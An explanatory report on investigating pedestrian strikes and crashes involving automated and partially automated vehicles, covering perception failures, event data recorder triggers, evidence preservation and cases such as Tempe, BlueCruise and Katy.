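# Investigating pedestrian strikes by automated vehicles: what the vehicle's own perception can prove, and what aftermarket modification changes

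## The systems, the possible causes and the people who investigate

When a vehicle that can steer or brake by itself hits a person, investigators have to establish what the vehicle did, what the people around it did, and which of these led to the injury. Much of this is ordinary crash investigation. The new element is the perception stack, the sensors and software that detect, classify and track what is around the vehicle. Although the perception stack may itself have failed, it often leaves a record of the seconds before impact that is more detailed than any bystander's memory.

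After a pedestrian strike, the driver, the manufacturer and a mechanic can point to different causes, and all their statements can be true. In an invented case, a man drives home after dark in a five-year-old crossover with a feature that steers, accelerates and brakes while he supervises. He has lowered the suspension and fitted a new front bumper cover over the factory radar. A woman steps out from behind a delivery van parked in the bicycle lane, some way short of the crosswalk, and the car hits her at 35 mph. The driver tells the police that the car was driving and did not react. The manufacturer answers that watching the road was the driver's job, that the records show his foot on the accelerator, and that it never approved the bumper. A mechanic then finds the brake pads worn almost to the metal.

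### From sensor to brake

Automated driving software usually works as a chain, in which each link uses the output of the one before. Engineers divide it in different ways. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe five modules: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, count four, one of which is localization, the vehicle's estimate of its own position. A crash investigator needs a finer division, because a person can drop out of the chain at any of these points:

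| Link | What happens there | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Cameras, radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) pick up the scene | Dirt, glare or a shifted mount degrades the signal |
| Detection | Software picks an object out of the signal | It finds nothing where a person is standing |
| Classification | Software labels the object: pedestrian, bicycle, vehicle, unknown | The label is wrong, or keeps changing |
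| Tracking | Software joins successive detections into one object with a speed and heading | One person becomes a series of new objects |
| Prediction | Software estimates where the object will go | It treats a walking person as stationary |
| Planning | Software computes a path and speed for the vehicle | The plan comes too late, or a design rule holds back braking |
| Command | The plan becomes instructions to steering, throttle and brakes | The instruction arrives late, or the driver's pedal takes precedence |
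| Brake | Brakes and tires slow the vehicle | Worn pads or a wet road lengthen the stop |

Several links failed in turn in the Tempe crash. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US body that investigates crashes for their causes, set out the sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, with the SUV at 44 mph, so the first two links worked. The software then labeled her a vehicle, an unknown object, a vehicle again, and eventually a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her tracking history. It therefore predicted either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel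 along the next lane. Uber's design also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software first placed her fully in the SUV's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. A design rule then delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. After that second, the braking that Uber permitted could no longer prevent the collision. In such cases, the design called for an audible alert and a gentle slowdown, without hard braking to reduce the force of the impact. The SUV hit her at 39 mph. Its automated system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

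Zheng and colleagues warn that an abnormal output may be the source of a failure, a knock-on effect, a reaction to some other error, or incidental, so an investigator who stops at the first one may miss the cause. The chain also runs in a loop. The modules may run thousands of times in one encounter, as Shaw and colleagues note, and each output moves the car and so changes what the sensors pick up next.

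In some newer systems, an investigator cannot inspect the links separately. *Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) describes "end-to-end" driving software, which maps raw sensor input directly to a planned path. Such software still has to do the jobs listed in the table, but there may be no separate record of each.

### Whose job it was to watch the road

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving features into levels from 0 to 5. The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 matters most for a pedestrian strike. Up to Level 2, according to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), "you are driving whenever these driver support features are engaged", even with your feet off the pedals. The crossover's feature is Level 2, or partial automation, which covers features that both steer and control speed while the driver supervises at all times.

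A feature at Level 3 or above is an automated driving system (ADS), which does the whole driving task within set conditions without human supervision. At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat must take over when the feature requests it, but Level 4 and 5 features do not require this (SAE, 2022). Level 4 today mostly means robotaxis in certain cities, and nobody has deployed Level 5, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The Cybercabs that Tesla put into commercial service in Austin in September 2026 have no steering wheel or pedals, so driver attention cannot be at issue (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

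*Driving Automation Definitions* states explicitly that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles, so one car can have features at several levels. Automatic emergency braking (AEB), the factory function that brakes by itself when it predicts a collision, counts as Level 0 because it helps only for a moment. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that vehicles with driving automation at any level can also have such crash-avoidance features. The crossover may therefore have two systems that could have braked for the woman, and an investigator has to ask about each.

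The automation level also doesn't settle whether someone must supervise a test vehicle. Uber's system was designed to drive its route by itself, but the company's procedures required an operator to watch over it with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake.

### Five families of cause

A strike has five possible kinds of cause: the automation, a mechanical fault, a modification, the driver, and the pedestrian or a bystander. In the Tempe crash, the NTSB examined all five and could rule out only a mechanical fault. Investigators checked the SUV's brakes, lights, suspension, electrical system, wheels and tires and found no defect that could have affected its performance. The automation misidentified the pedestrian. Uber's modification switched off Volvo's collision warning and AEB whenever the Uber system was driving. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television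 show, looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The pedestrian crossed at night away from a crosswalk, with methamphetamine in her blood.

Four explanations of one death can all be true. The usual test for a cause, the but-for test, is whether the harm would have happened without it. Several factors can pass this test at once, since a crash like this one happens only if every layer of protection fails within the same few seconds. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the pedestrian or soften the impact. Volvo also simulated the SUV with its disabled AEB turned on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The SUV avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have avoided fewer collisions, but the simulations still suggest that restoring AEB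 alone could have saved her. Blaming one factor does not reduce the blame due to another.

One cause can also lead to another. The NTSB called the operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to pay less attention when they supervise a machine that rarely fails. In the invented case, the bumper cover might weaken the radar signal, so that the modification causes the automation to fail. If the driver trusted the feature because it had always worked before he changed the bumper, that trust would be a third cause.

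Modifications can also make it hard to establish which system was controlling a car when it crashed. In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation into openpilot, software that runs on an aftermarket device and steers or brakes a car through its existing controls. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reported that the five crashes killed three people and injured 11. The Chinese motor-industry magazine 汽车商业评论, in *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), cautioned that a device that was switched on was not necessarily controlling the car. On some models openpilot controls both steering and speed, while on others the factory cruise control still brakes the car.

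Sometimes the automated vehicle is almost incidental to the crash. In July 2026, in Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary robotaxi operated by Waymo. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces this account, which is Waymo's own. If it is right, the ADS was engaged but did not contribute to the injury.

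### Cause, defect, fault and liability

People arguing about a crash often confuse four different claims. A *cause* is a factor that helped bring about the harm. A *defect* is a safety problem in a product, usually shared by a whole model or software version. *Fault* is a failure by a person or company to act as they should have, though engineers also use the word for a bug, which can cause confusion. *Liability* is the legal consequence, meaning who must pay or face punishment under rules that differ from place to place.

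Defect, cause, fault and liability are separate questions. A vehicle can have a defect without being in a crash. In October 2026 NHTSA opened a petition alleging that Tesla robotaxis speed in active school zones, and its summary, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes or injuries. Waymo recalled its software over robotaxis that drove past stopped school buses, again with no collisions reported, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Worn brake pads can cause a death even if the car had no defect when it was sold. The fault may lie with an owner who skipped maintenance, and a court may also find somebody else liable.

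A formal statement of cause is selective. In the Tempe case, the NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's crossing, and Arizona's thin oversight of testing as contributing factors. The statement does not mention the software's changing labels, which the board treated as an expected limitation of an unfinished system. The board held that the danger depended on the safeguards around that system. This choice is sensible for a body whose purpose is to prevent the next crash, but an engineer asked to repair the software would have started with the labels.

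### Who investigates, and to what standard

One crash can bring in every kind of investigator. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla ran into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that the driver had overridden the car's Full Self-Driving feature by pressing the accelerator all the way, and that the car had exceeded 70 mph. This matched the county police's earlier findings, according to McClenagan's *Preliminary NTSB findings* (2026). By then the driver faced a manslaughter charge, and the family had sued him and Tesla. NHTSA also had its own inquiry open, according to Campbell's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (2026). An Associated Press headline, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving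 feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), presented the finding as one about blame, although the NTSB does not assign blame.

Police investigate whether someone committed an offense. They need probable cause to make an arrest, and prosecutors must later prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The NTSB also uses "probable cause" to mean its conclusion about why a crash happened. The term has both meanings in the Tempe report, where a police drug-recognition expert found no probable cause to take the operator's blood, and the board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was her inattention.

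*Nature of investigation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes the NTSB's inquiries as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties". Under a rule reproduced by CustomsMobile, the NTSB has first access to the wreckage and priority over other federal agencies, except when a crime is suspected. Those agencies may assist but may not take part in deciding the probable cause. A federal statute keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil suits for damages. The NTSB takes few cases. Its list of *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026) showed two completed and two under way in April 2026, one of them into a Waymo vehicle that struck a 9-year-old crossing midblock in Santa Monica, California.

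NHTSA focuses on the product rather than the single crash. According to the Congressional Research Service, it can require a recall when it finds a defect, a breach of federal safety standards or an unreasonable safety risk, and its investigations generally take 4 to 18 months. It learns of many cases from manufacturers, which must report certain crashes to it.

The company's own engineers usually have the best access to the data and the strongest interest in the answer. They apply the standard of debugging, which Shaw and colleagues divide into locating, explaining and repairing a fault, with success meaning that the failed test now passes. An engineer can meet that standard without showing that the bug injured anyone. Outside investigators still depend on these engineers. In Tempe, Uber supplied the data and, at the NTSB's request, a playback of the sensor record. The board could verify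 part of this material because Volvo's factory modules had separately recorded the vehicle's motion.

Experts hired for a lawsuit are the last to investigate, often years after the collision. Each side pays its own experts. A US federal judge admits their opinions only if those opinions rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. In most civil claims, the plaintiff must then show that a point is more likely true than not. Criminal courts require stronger proof, so one may acquit a driver whom a civil court holds liable on the same evidence.

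### Witness, analyst or judge

An investigator might use the perception stack to get evidence of what the sensors detected, to help work out what happened and in what order, or to determine what caused the strike.

Investigators need to check the vehicle's own records against other evidence. The Tempe record correctly showed something in the road 5.6 seconds before impact but misidentified it. The pedestrian may also have been visible sooner than the forward video suggests. She appears in it only in the last two seconds, but NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the recording.

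Software can already do some of the analyst's work, though so far in programs separate from the perception stack. Zheng and colleagues built a tool that reads the recording of a failed drive, together with the design documents and source code, and looks for the module and then the code responsible. On real bugs in Apollo, an open-source driving platform, it reached 77.8 percent accuracy when allowed five candidates. But it searches only within the driving software, so it can identify a faulty planner but not a distracted driver. *CorrectAD* (2025), a system for improving end-to-end planners, uses an AI model to examine video of a collision and choose the "ultimate cause" from three options: foreground, background or weather. That may be adequate for deciding what to train the planner on next, but in the case of the crossover it would exclude the brake pads, the bumper and the driver as possible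 causes.

The crossover's log may well show where the woman was and when the radar first detected her. It is much less clear how far the same perception stack can explain the strike or establish its cause, since the stack is itself a possible cause and the owner has altered the car around it.

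## Securing the vehicle and obtaining its records

A pedestrian strike can leave several digital records, all easy to lose. Some data last only while the car has power, later driving can overwrite others, and the rest may stay on a company's servers until somebody asks for them. A person's body is usually too light to set off the crash recorder that police know best, which responds to the jolt of a heavy collision.

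### From the roadside to the evidence room

Once the police have closed the road around the crossover, they first make the car safe by stopping it from rolling, dealing with any fire or damaged battery, and keeping clear of airbags that have not fired. Carelessness at this stage can injure people and destroy evidence. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets international rules for event data recorders (EDRs). It provides that when a recorder's memory is full, an airbag deployment overwrites any earlier event that the recorder has not locked. An airbag that goes off in the tow yard could therefore erase the record of the strike.

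Fire is a bigger threat, but it does not always destroy every record. In April 2021 a Tesla Model S left a road near Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned, and both men in it died. The NTSB (2021) reported that the fire destroyed the car's data storage device but only damaged its restraint control module, which can record speed, seat belt use, acceleration and airbag deployment. Investigators recovered the module, the car's best remaining record, and took it to the board's recorder laboratory. They also had footage from the owner's home security cameras of him getting into the driver's seat, and tests with an exemplar vehicle showed that Tesla's automatic steering was not available on that road.

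The police then isolate the car from remote access and updates. They can move it to a shielded space or have a technician disconnect its modem, and they keep phones and diagnostic tools away from it. Otherwise, an update could replace the software that was driving, or somebody could delete data. A group at the IEEE, an engineers' association, warned that outsiders could use the diagnostic port to delete or obtain crash data, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026). Isolation also prevents the car from uploading any data it had not yet sent, so investigators have to look for that data in the car itself.

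Investigators should photograph the car next, before anyone moves the seat or lifts the car. For the crossover, the photographs should show the dashboard display, the pedals, the seat position, the ride height, any dirt on the cameras, and how the bumper cover fits over the radar. Without them, nobody can later tell crash damage from towing damage, or check a company's explanation against the car's condition at the scene.

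The next task is to preserve volatile memory, which holds data only while it has power. An EDR constantly overwrites old readings in volatile memory with new ones, and it saves readings to permanent memory only when something triggers it. Regulation 160 states that EDR tools cannot retrieve data from volatile memory, so an investigator can do little about an event that the EDR failed to save. Other computers in the car, including any add-on device, may still hold useful data or be partway through saving it. Disconnecting the 12-volt battery can destroy that data, but leaving the car on lets new data overwrite it. Someone who knows the system should decide whether to disconnect the power, and if firefighters have already cut it, the investigator should record when.

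Investigators then copy the permanent storage, a step called imaging. Police can often read an EDR with commercial equipment, but other modules may need the manufacturer's tools. A module that nobody can read yet is still worth keeping. Without a copy, the data exists only in a device where it can still change, and the other side's expert cannot check the reading.

Investigators also record the versions of the driving software, sensor software, maps and any add-on software, along with the driver's settings. Without these details, engineers cannot be sure that a replay uses the same software that was running at the time of the collision, and they may not know whether the car had received a recall repair.

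Preservation demands should go out the same day to the manufacturer and to the maker of any add-on device, which may keep its own logs. Each demand includes the vehicle identification number, the time and place of the crash, and a request that the company suspend routine deletion and keep the raw data as well as any summary. A company that has not heard of the crash has no reason to stop deleting data. Even if it has, the parties may later disagree about what data it held, as they did over Tesla's data in the *Benavides* case.

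The last step is to keep a custody log, starting at the scene and continuing throughout. It lists who held each item, which tool read it and each time someone switched the car on. The log matters because Regulation 160 leaves the date, time, location and vehicle identification number out of the required EDR data, so a file may contain nothing that ties it to a particular crash. The recorder does store the ignition cycle count at the crash and again at the download. If the count has risen by nine but the log lists only two power-ups, someone has switched the car on without recording it.

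Investigators also need the legal right to read the data. In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes EDR data the property of the vehicle's owner or lessee. Anyone else may read it only under one of the statute's exceptions.

### Where the records are

| Record | What it can show | Who holds it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDR | A few seconds of speed, pedal use, seat belts and crash forces | The car, usually in the airbag module | Survives power loss once saved; a later event may overwrite it unless the recorder has locked it |
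| System log | Detected objects, operating mode, plans and commands | The car, the company's servers or both | The company decides; some cars save only seconds |
| Cameras | The road, and whether a person was visible | A module in the car, the company, or the owner's dashcam | From a few stills to hours of video, which newer video may replace |
| Driver-monitoring data | Direction of gaze, alerts, sometimes a picture of the driver | A separate module in the car | The company decides; may cover only the last few seconds |
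| Telematics (data the car sends to its maker by radio) | Mode changes, speed, alerts, location | The manufacturer's servers | The company's retention policy |
| Phone | Calls, messages, app use | The owner has the device; the carrier or app company has its own records | Until the user deletes data or the company's retention period ends |

The system log varies most from one vehicle to another. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe kept a continuous record of what it detected and how it labeled it. A privately owned car with partial automation may save fragments in several modules, each with its own trigger and clock. Investigators have to align the timestamps before they can combine the fragments, and the time in the police report may not match any of them. In a Philadelphia crash described below, the police recorded the impact at 3:20 a.m., but the car recorded it at 3:16.

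Phone records can also take far longer than expected. In a San Antonio crash, the driver had a second phone with an internet-calling number. The NTSB sent several subpoenas to Google, which owned the number, but still had no data when it published its report two years later.

### Why a pedestrian may not set off the recorder

Under the US rule, 49 CFR Part 563, an EDR must save an event when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or other single-use restraint fires. The speed threshold works out to an average of about 1.5 g, which hard braking does not normally reach. This keeps ordinary driving out of the memory, but also most pedestrian strikes.

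Take a 2,200 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 km/h (25 mph). If the pedestrian ends up moving with the car, the two share the momentum that the car had before:

2,200 × 40 = (2,200 + 75) × v, so v ≈ 38.7 km/h

The car loses about 1.3 km/h, a sixth of the 8 km/h the EDR requires. By the same arithmetic, it would have to hit the person at about 243 km/h to lose that much. Braking at 0.8 g takes off another 4.2 km/h in 150 milliseconds, for a total of roughly 5.6 km/h, which is still not enough.

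Measurements support this estimate. In *Need for a biofidelic dummy to determine triggers for Event Data Recording* (2025), the German crash-reconstruction expert Weyde described crash tests with an 80 kg dummy built to move like a human body. No car in these tests lost more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Weyde also presented a case in which a Volkswagen Touran killed a pedestrian at 100 km/h. A separate accident recorder in the car measured a loss of about 6 km/h over 150 milliseconds, with the brakes already on, and the car's EDR saved nothing.

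Investigators should therefore expect to find an empty EDR in many pedestrian-strike cases. An empty EDR does not show that the impact was light or that someone erased the data.

Other triggers can preserve the event even if the jolt does not. Some cars have a hood that pops up to cushion a pedestrian's head. Regulation 160 requires the EDR to record and lock the data when such a system fires, and in one of Weyde's cases this saved the record even though the car had lost only 5 km/h. The US definition mentions only restraints. The EDR is also triggered when a seat belt pretensioner or airbag fires, or when there is a hard second impact, such as with a parked car. If that impact comes within a few seconds of the strike, the saved data may cover both. Manufacturers can set other triggers for their own modules, such as AEB or sudden braking, so an investigator should ask about each module separately.

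Better triggers are possible. Weyde and Germany's federal highway research institute favor one based on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A body hitting a car produces a sharp spike in jerk even when the car barely slows. They found that collisions above 15 km/h stood out clearly from normal driving and hard braking, but still wanted more tests to check that the trigger is robust.

A draft amendment to Regulation 160 from August 2026 would set separate trigger conditions for pedestrian collisions and also have the car save data when it commands emergency braking, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The emergency-braking trigger would help only if the car detected the person. Otherwise, investigators would depend on the impact trigger.

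### Longer recordings and automation flags

Part 563 regulates what an EDR must do if a car has one, but it does not require cars to have one. Nearly all new US cars do. The original rule called for five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings per second. In December 2024, an NHTSA rule also titled *Event Data Recorders* extended this to 20 seconds with ten readings per second. At 40 km/h, a car travels 5.6 meters between readings at the old rate and 1.1 meters at the new one. At the old rate, a brief press of the wrong pedal can fall between two readings.

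Few cars on the road will have the longer recording for some time. NHTSA first set a deadline of September 1, 2027, but manufacturers objected that they needed more memory, and more backup power to save the data if the car's electrical system failed. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that the change needed only minimal software work and a little memory. In May 2026 NHTSA largely sided with the manufacturers, partly because it feared that some would switch their recorders off. The requirement now applies to 25 percent of a manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles from September 1, 2028, and rises in yearly steps to all of them from September 1, 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032, and companies that alter vehicles or build them in stages have until 2033.

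The extra 15 seconds could show when a driver first lifted off the accelerator. But the change doesn't help if the strike fails to trigger the recorder, and neither version of the rule requires an EDR to record whether partial automation was engaged.

European rules go further on both points. The EU has required EDRs in new car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. Regulation 160 uses the same 8 km/h threshold as the US rule, but it also makes the deployment of a pedestrian-protection system a trigger for recording and requires storage for at least three events. The NTSB describes the EU mandate as covering the state of all safety and accident-avoidance systems for 30 seconds before the event, which would include partial automation. According to Weyde, the EDR records the car's acceleration, steering angle and rotation for only five seconds, at two readings per second.

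UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, a Level 3 feature that UNECE describes as "in primary control of the vehicle" once activated. Vehicles with these systems need a data storage system for automated driving. According to NHTSA, an EDR stores a series of measurements around a crash, while the automated-driving recorder stores timestamped flags that show whether the human or the machine was driving. Because a change of control can create a flag without any impact, such a recorder could show that the system was driving when the car hit someone too light to trigger the EDR. It would not show the car's path or where the person was standing.

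In June 2026 the UN body responsible for vehicle rules adopted a broader regulation for automated driving systems that also requires dedicated data storage (UN News, 2026). While the regulation was still a draft, the expert group on recorders agreed to require images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The Philadelphia crash shows how badly investigators need such images. NHTSA has so far declined to adopt an IEEE standard for automated-driving recorders, which it treats as separate from EDRs. The crossover's feature is Level 2, so these automated-driving rules would not cover it.

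### Two BlueCruise crashes and their records

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 showed how much data can be missing even when a car has several recorders. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) covers both. A Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stopped vehicles in San Antonio on February 24, and another did so in Philadelphia on March 3. Both crashes happened on highways at night, at more than 70 mph, with Ford's hands-free partial automation system, BlueCruise, engaged. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

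These were crashes into stopped vehicles, not ordinary pedestrian strikes, although one of the two men killed in Philadelphia was standing beside a car and the other was getting out of his. The difference matters for the records because the Fords' speed changed by 34 and 40 mph, far more than an EDR needs to record an event.

| Record | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| EDR | Five seconds: 74.7 mph at impact, no braking, AEB on but not activated | Five seconds: 72.4 mph at impact, no braking, AEB on but not activated |
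| Driver-monitoring module | Five seconds of gaze data and one picture | Five seconds of gaze data and one picture |
| BlueCruise module | Nothing about the crash | Two seconds of detection data before impact, and six road images |
| Continuous telematics | Ended 5 minutes 30 seconds before impact | Nothing from the trip |
| Driver-alert telematics | Alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact | Alert 26 seconds before impact |
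| Automatic emergency call | No call to San Antonio police | Call attempted, with no information about BlueCruise |

The gaze data from San Antonio are detailed enough to contradict the software, which rated the driver attentive with medium to high confidence. In the last five seconds he looked at the center screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, or one second in total. (Elsewhere the NTSB gives a total of 0.4 seconds, but only the itemized glances and the screen looks together add up to five seconds.) The software defined distraction as looking away continuously for more than five seconds, and a forward glance of just 0.2 seconds restarted the timer.

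Five seconds of gaze data could not show whether this was a brief lapse. The telematics included two earlier alerts directing the driver to look back at the road. The NTSB combined the two records and estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

In Philadelphia, the software recorded the driver as looking forward for all five seconds, but the image from two seconds before impact showed a dark object in her left hand, near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another person in an exemplar vehicle, matched her posture and had him look at a phone in the same place. The software classified his gaze as directed at the windshield, so the gaze record cannot rule out that she was reading a phone. The NTSB considered phone use likely, although the test does not prove it and the police could not download the data from her phone.

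In the Philadelphia crash, the moving car's camera saved one road image per second, at only 160 by 120 pixels, and the car travelled about 106 feet between images. The image from one second before impact shows another car roughly 100 feet ahead, with the apparent shape of a person on its left. At the same moment, the module's combined camera and radar output was "No vehicle". It first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero, when AEB required five out of five. An investigator with only the list of detected objects might have concluded that the road was clear until the last half second. The image showed that the other car was already there and that the software had missed it.

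A car ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stopped vehicles shortly before. Two seconds were still too few for the NTSB to determine whether that car had hidden the stopped vehicles until it was too late for the Ford to react.

The San Antonio module should have saved the same kind of data but recorded nothing. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power might explain this. Police photographs and body-camera video showed the Ford's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car had some power. Without the police footage, Ford's suggestion would have been hard to test. The NTSB never established why the module failed.

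Ford's telematics were a poor substitute because the company had designed them to evaluate BlueCruise, not to reconstruct crashes. They did not transmit whether the airbags had fired, so Ford didn't know about either crash at first. An investigator who waits for the manufacturer to call may therefore lose a month. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash after 13 days, from the driver's post on an owners' forum that its staff monitored, and of the Philadelphia crash after 32 days, when the NTSB contacted it.

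Access to the data was another obstacle. Police read the EDRs themselves, but only Ford could retrieve and decode the BlueCruise and driver-monitoring data, and it needed a special tool from a supplier for the driver-monitoring data. The NTSB concluded that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have determined whether BlueCruise was on.

In letters sent in April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require three things of new cars with Level 2 features:

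- a telematics system that notifies the manufacturer of reportable crashes;
- an EDR that records whether these features were available and engaged, what alerts the driver received, and any system faults;
- driver monitoring that adds up short glances away and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.

The NTSB asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring in the same way, to require AEB whenever BlueCruise is on, and to limit speeding under BlueCruise. It also asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines for partial automation. The NTSB cannot enforce these requests. As early as 2017, it had asked for automation data to be recorded, and it closed those requests in 2026 after classing the response as unacceptable. NHTSA had planned to consider adding such data to Part 563, but dropped the plan in 2025.

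### What manufacturers must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) or Level 2 partial automation. They must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it and someone died, someone went to a hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The NTSB says towing alone is also enough for Level 2, while PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) lists it only for an ADS. A pedestrian strike is reportable in both accounts.

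The 30-second window is deliberately wide, so the manufacturer would still have to report the strike if the crossover's driver had switched the feature off 20 seconds earlier. A report therefore establishes that the system was engaged at some point in those 30 seconds, but not that it was in control at impact.

Since June 2025, companies have had to report such a crash within five days of learning of it. In May 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to continue collecting the reports in a streamlined form and invited comments until June 25. It expected about 9,574 reports a year from 110 companies and estimated that the changes would cut the paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, without personal details or information that companies claim is confidential.

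From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 crash reports, about 85 percent of the total, while Ford filed 35 and nine manufacturers filed fewer than ten each. Fleet size and system performance may explain some of the gap, but the NTSB points to a simpler reason, which is that companies differ in how they learn of crashes. Telematics alerted Tesla to 83 percent of the crashes it reported. NHTSA's database lists telematics as the source for only two of Ford's reports, and drivers or their representatives for 16. Because a company has to report only the crashes it learns about, a low count may mean that it misses many crashes rather than that its cars rarely crash. An investigator who finds no report for a particular strike also cannot conclude that the automation was off.

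## Separating driver input and mechanical faults from automated control

In many cars the driver can press the accelerator while the automation keeps steering, so a record that driving automation was engaged does not show whether the driver or the software controlled the steering or the speed. Investigators therefore trace the steering, accelerator and brake separately, second by second, and then check whether the car carried out the driver's or software's commands.

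### Building the control timeline

For each control, the timeline should show what the automation requested, what the driver did, and how the car responded at every moment. Pedal sensors record what the driver's feet did. Steering input is harder to attribute because the wheel turns the same way whether a hand or the steering motor moves it. A separate sensor measures how hard the driver is twisting the wheel, so investigators should ask for that reading as well as the steering angle.

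Investigators usually set the impact as time zero and align the records on events that appear in more than one of them, such as a turn signal recorded by both the log and a neighbor's camera. They also need to know how often each device takes a reading. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) compares two records from a Tesla Model 3. The EDR stored the speed five times a second, with a delay of up to 200 milliseconds, while the car's log stored it once a second, with a delay of up to 10 milliseconds. The timeline should be left blank between entries, because a pedal may have moved without being recorded.

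For the crossover in the invented case, the timeline might look like this:

| Seconds before impact | Steering | Accelerator | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Feature keeps the lane | Feature holds 32 mph; driver's foot is off the pedal | No request from the feature; pedal untouched |
| 3 | Feature keeps the lane | Driver presses lightly and the speed starts to rise | No request; pedal untouched |
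| 1 | Feature keeps the lane | Driver still pressing, at 35 mph | No request; pedal untouched |
| 0.3 | Driver pulls the wheel left | Driver lifts off | No request; driver's foot has not reached the pedal |

A status flag could read "engaged" in all four rows, even though the driver was pressing the accelerator in two of them. The brake column is more useful because it shows that the feature never requested braking, so the driver did not cancel a request by pressing the accelerator. The van may have hidden the woman, the radar may have missed her, or the software may make no braking requests while the driver is pressing the accelerator. Engineers can check the last possibility in the design documents or by replay.

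The functions that a driver override suspends depend on the system. *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash*, from Marquette University Law School, reports that the trial evidence in the *Benavides* case showed that pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control that adjusts speed to traffic, but left automatic steering, collision warning and AEB on. The article leaves open whether Tesla's newer Full Self-Driving feature (FSD) works the same way. An investigator has to establish which functions an override suspends in the software version in the car.

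### The Katy crash

The distracted BlueCruise drivers and Uber's operator in Tempe were looking away while the automation drove, but the driver in the Katy crash of June 19, 2026, was pressing a pedal. At about 8:03 p.m., in daylight on a dry road, his Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street with a 30 mph limit. It continued straight over a driveway and through the front of a house, killing Martha Avila inside.

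The driver told police that he had been using FSD, which is partial automation despite its name. He said that he was on a delivery run, changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out", according to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026). The last thing he remembered was driving on Highway 6 with FSD on, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026). The sheriff's office included his claim in its first statement, saying that he was operating the car "with an automated driving assistance system" (Hemingway and Pereira, 2026, *Tesla allegedly in autopilot mode crashes into Texas house, woman killed*).

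Tesla replied on social media within days. Elon Musk, its chief executive, wrote that the driver's account "makes no sense" because FSD drives slowly through neighborhoods, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, added that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way, reached 73 mph and kept pressing after the crash.

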